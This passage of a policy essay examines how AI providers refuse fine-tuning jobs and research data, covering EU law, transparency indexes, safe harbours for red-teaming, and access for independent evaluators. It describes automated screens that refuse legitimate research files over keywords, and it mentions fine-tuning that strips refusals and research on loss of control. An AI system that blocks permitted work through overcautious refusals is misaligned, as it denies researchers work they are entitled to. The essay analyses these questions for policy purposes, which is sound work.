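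The provider's argument seems slightly stronger, because a refused job doesn't easily fit any of the four kinds of restriction. But the phrase "in whole or in part" could support the customer's reading, and a regulator focused on the law's purpose might well accept it. No court or regulator appears to have decided the question. A customer in the EU could test it by complaining to the national authority that enforces the DSA.

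The customer's case is weaker when the provider blocks a model after a post-training check. Article 17 concerns information that the user provided, but the provider's machines produced the model. The customer would have to argue that the provider was objecting to the training data rather than the model, which is often untrue.

OpenAI left fine-tuning out of its DSA reports, apparently because it believes the law doesn't require it to report on that service, though this is only the company's view of its own duties. Even if Article 17 did apply, it would give customers a right to an explanation but not a right to appeal to the provider. The DSA's rules on internal complaints and out-of-court settlement apply only to online platforms, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines as services that store information and spread it to the public.

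The EU tightened its supervision of OpenAI this year, but this does little for developers whose files are refused. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study certain risks to society. The obligations begin in January 2027, the same month OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs. They centre on ChatGPT's search function, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think one could argue for including the chat function in OpenAI's risk assessment. Extending the obligations to fine-tuning, a separate service for developers, would be much harder.

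Another European law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, requires some online services to give business customers a statement of reasons for restricting or suspending them. It almost certainly doesn't cover fine-tuning. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, explains that the service must connect businesses with consumers and have a contract with both, as an online marketplace does. A company that fine-tunes a model for a university isn't connecting the university with consumers.

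The regulation was still in force in late October 2026, although the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to repeal it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, describes a compromise that would keep some of the regulation's provisions. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

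Outside the EU, customers mostly depend on their contracts. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they reject a credit application, but no general US law requires a company to explain why it won't train a model on someone's data.

### What the transparency index measures

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates AI companies on how much they disclose. Three of its original 100 indicators, from 2023, bear on refusals. A company could earn one point each for disclosing how it enforces its usage policy, giving users a justification when it acts against them, and disclosing a way to appeal.

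The index therefore gives companies credit for being open about enforcement, but three points out of 100 have little effect on the total. Companies also earn these points for disclosing a process, however well it works. A company that answers every appeal within a day gets the same point as one that publishes an email address for appeals and never replies. A company could also earn the point for justification by explaining account closures, even if it rejects training files without giving a reason.

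Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score in the index's latest edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the drop may come from changes to the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were in the middle of the ranking, and the index didn't rate Microsoft. A researcher can't tell from these totals how a company will treat a refused file.

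A newer review, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, deals more directly with enforcement. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it covered more than 150 documents about 13 providers. One of the four practices it examined was whether providers report incidents and violations of their policies. Neither project tests the checks themselves, which would require a set of research files with known contents and the providers' permission to submit them.

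### A safe harbour for researchers

Some researchers want providers to go beyond explanations and appeals by protecting independent research in advance. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies voluntarily protect researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would prevent their accounts from being suspended.

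The proposal grew out of a conflict between usage policies and safety research. To find out whether a model will produce threats, a researcher has to ask it for threats, and the provider's monitoring may flag this as abuse. The Canadian researchers who received a warning for "Political Campaigning" ran into this problem, and a technical safe harbour might have let them keep the ten questions they dropped.

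A safe harbour would do less for someone with a refused training file. It stops a provider from punishing a researcher, but it doesn't oblige the provider to train the model. The university group could keep its account and still have no grader. The group would also need a right of access, or at least a promise that a person will review research files before the provider refuses them.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue for such access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They say evaluators who can only prompt a model and read its answers will miss problems that deeper access, including fine-tuning, would reveal. A model may refuse to explain something even though it can. If a little fine-tuning removes the refusal, an evaluator can find out what the model can do, and so can anyone else who manages to fine-tune it.

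The argument is particularly strong for companies that sell fine-tuning, because their customers create new versions of the model every day, and testers learn little about those versions by testing only the original. The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo were possible only because OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune the model, and Tagade and colleagues lost part of their study when OpenAI blocked some of their models.

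European policy has moved partly in this direction. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic have signed it. For the most capable models, signatories agree to give independent evaluators enough free access to assess severe risks. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who respect certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service or misusing other people's data. This second commitment is quite close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

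The code concentrates on a few severe risks, namely chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. A study of emergent misalignment might qualify as research on loss of control, but a study of abusive comments under local news stories wouldn't fit any of these categories. The companies also choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish themselves. These commitments don't guarantee that a provider will accept a particular training file.

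### Misuse, cost and who counts as a researcher

Providers have good reasons to be careful about such access. Someone could get it with a false identity or a stolen account, and a genuine researcher could be careless with a harmful model.

Hosted fine-tuning is a fairly good place for risky experiments, however, because the weights never leave the provider's machines. The provider can restrict the finished model to a few named people, record how they use it and delete it on an agreed date. A researcher who turns to an open-weight model after a refusal has none of these controls. Refusing the file may protect the provider, but it doesn't necessarily make the experiment safer. This argument is weaker for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, where a few minutes with a dangerous model could do lasting harm and a provider is right to demand much more of researchers.

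The workload seems manageable. If a provider received 300 applications a year and spent four hours on each, reviewing them would take 1,200 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Researchers could pay for the training itself, as they do now. Demand might grow once a scheme became known, but a provider could limit the number of places and publish the limit, which would at least be clearer than leaving researchers without a reply for a month.

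The hardest question is who decides who counts as a researcher. A company that makes this decision itself can favour friendly laboratories and turn away its critics, perhaps without meaning to, but letting anyone claim the title offers no protection against misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either leave the choice to trusted outside bodies, such as universities, or commit to a transparent process with a right of appeal.

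Under the DSA, for example, a national regulator decides whether researchers qualify for access to a very large platform's non-public data, considering their independence, funding and data security. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. The regulator's approval doesn't depend on whether Google likes the question. A similar arrangement for fine-tuning would need new rules, take longer than a company's own form, and favour established institutions. The DSA partly offsets this bias by letting researchers without such approval, including those at nonprofits, collect data that is already public.

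### A private veto over research

A company may normally choose its customers, and the university group can still train its grader on an open-weight model. But only the owner of a leading commercial model and its partners can offer access to it. If OpenAI won't let a team fine-tune GPT-4.1 in a certain way, the team can't run the same experiment through a competitor. This gives OpenAI some control over what outsiders can learn about its product. A drug company would have a similar conflict of interest if it could decide which independent trials of its medicines went ahead, however honest its staff were.

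There is no evidence that any provider has used its file screen to stop embarrassing research. The known refusals look much more like a classifier reacting to certain words and subjects. But unintended refusals can distort research too. If teams that study threats or suicide give up or cut their data, the published literature will contain less about the situations where a model is most likely to do harm.

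Universities already use ethics boards to decide whether sensitive research should go ahead. A board reads the research plan, asks about the people who might be harmed and gives reasons for its decision, and the researchers can revise the plan and apply again. Boards are often slow, and few have members who know much about fine-tuning. Still, a board might approve the university group's study after two months of review, and an automatic screen might then reject the data in minutes because of words the board had read and accepted. The provider could agree to have a person review any research file with ethics approval before rejecting it, while keeping its right to refuse.
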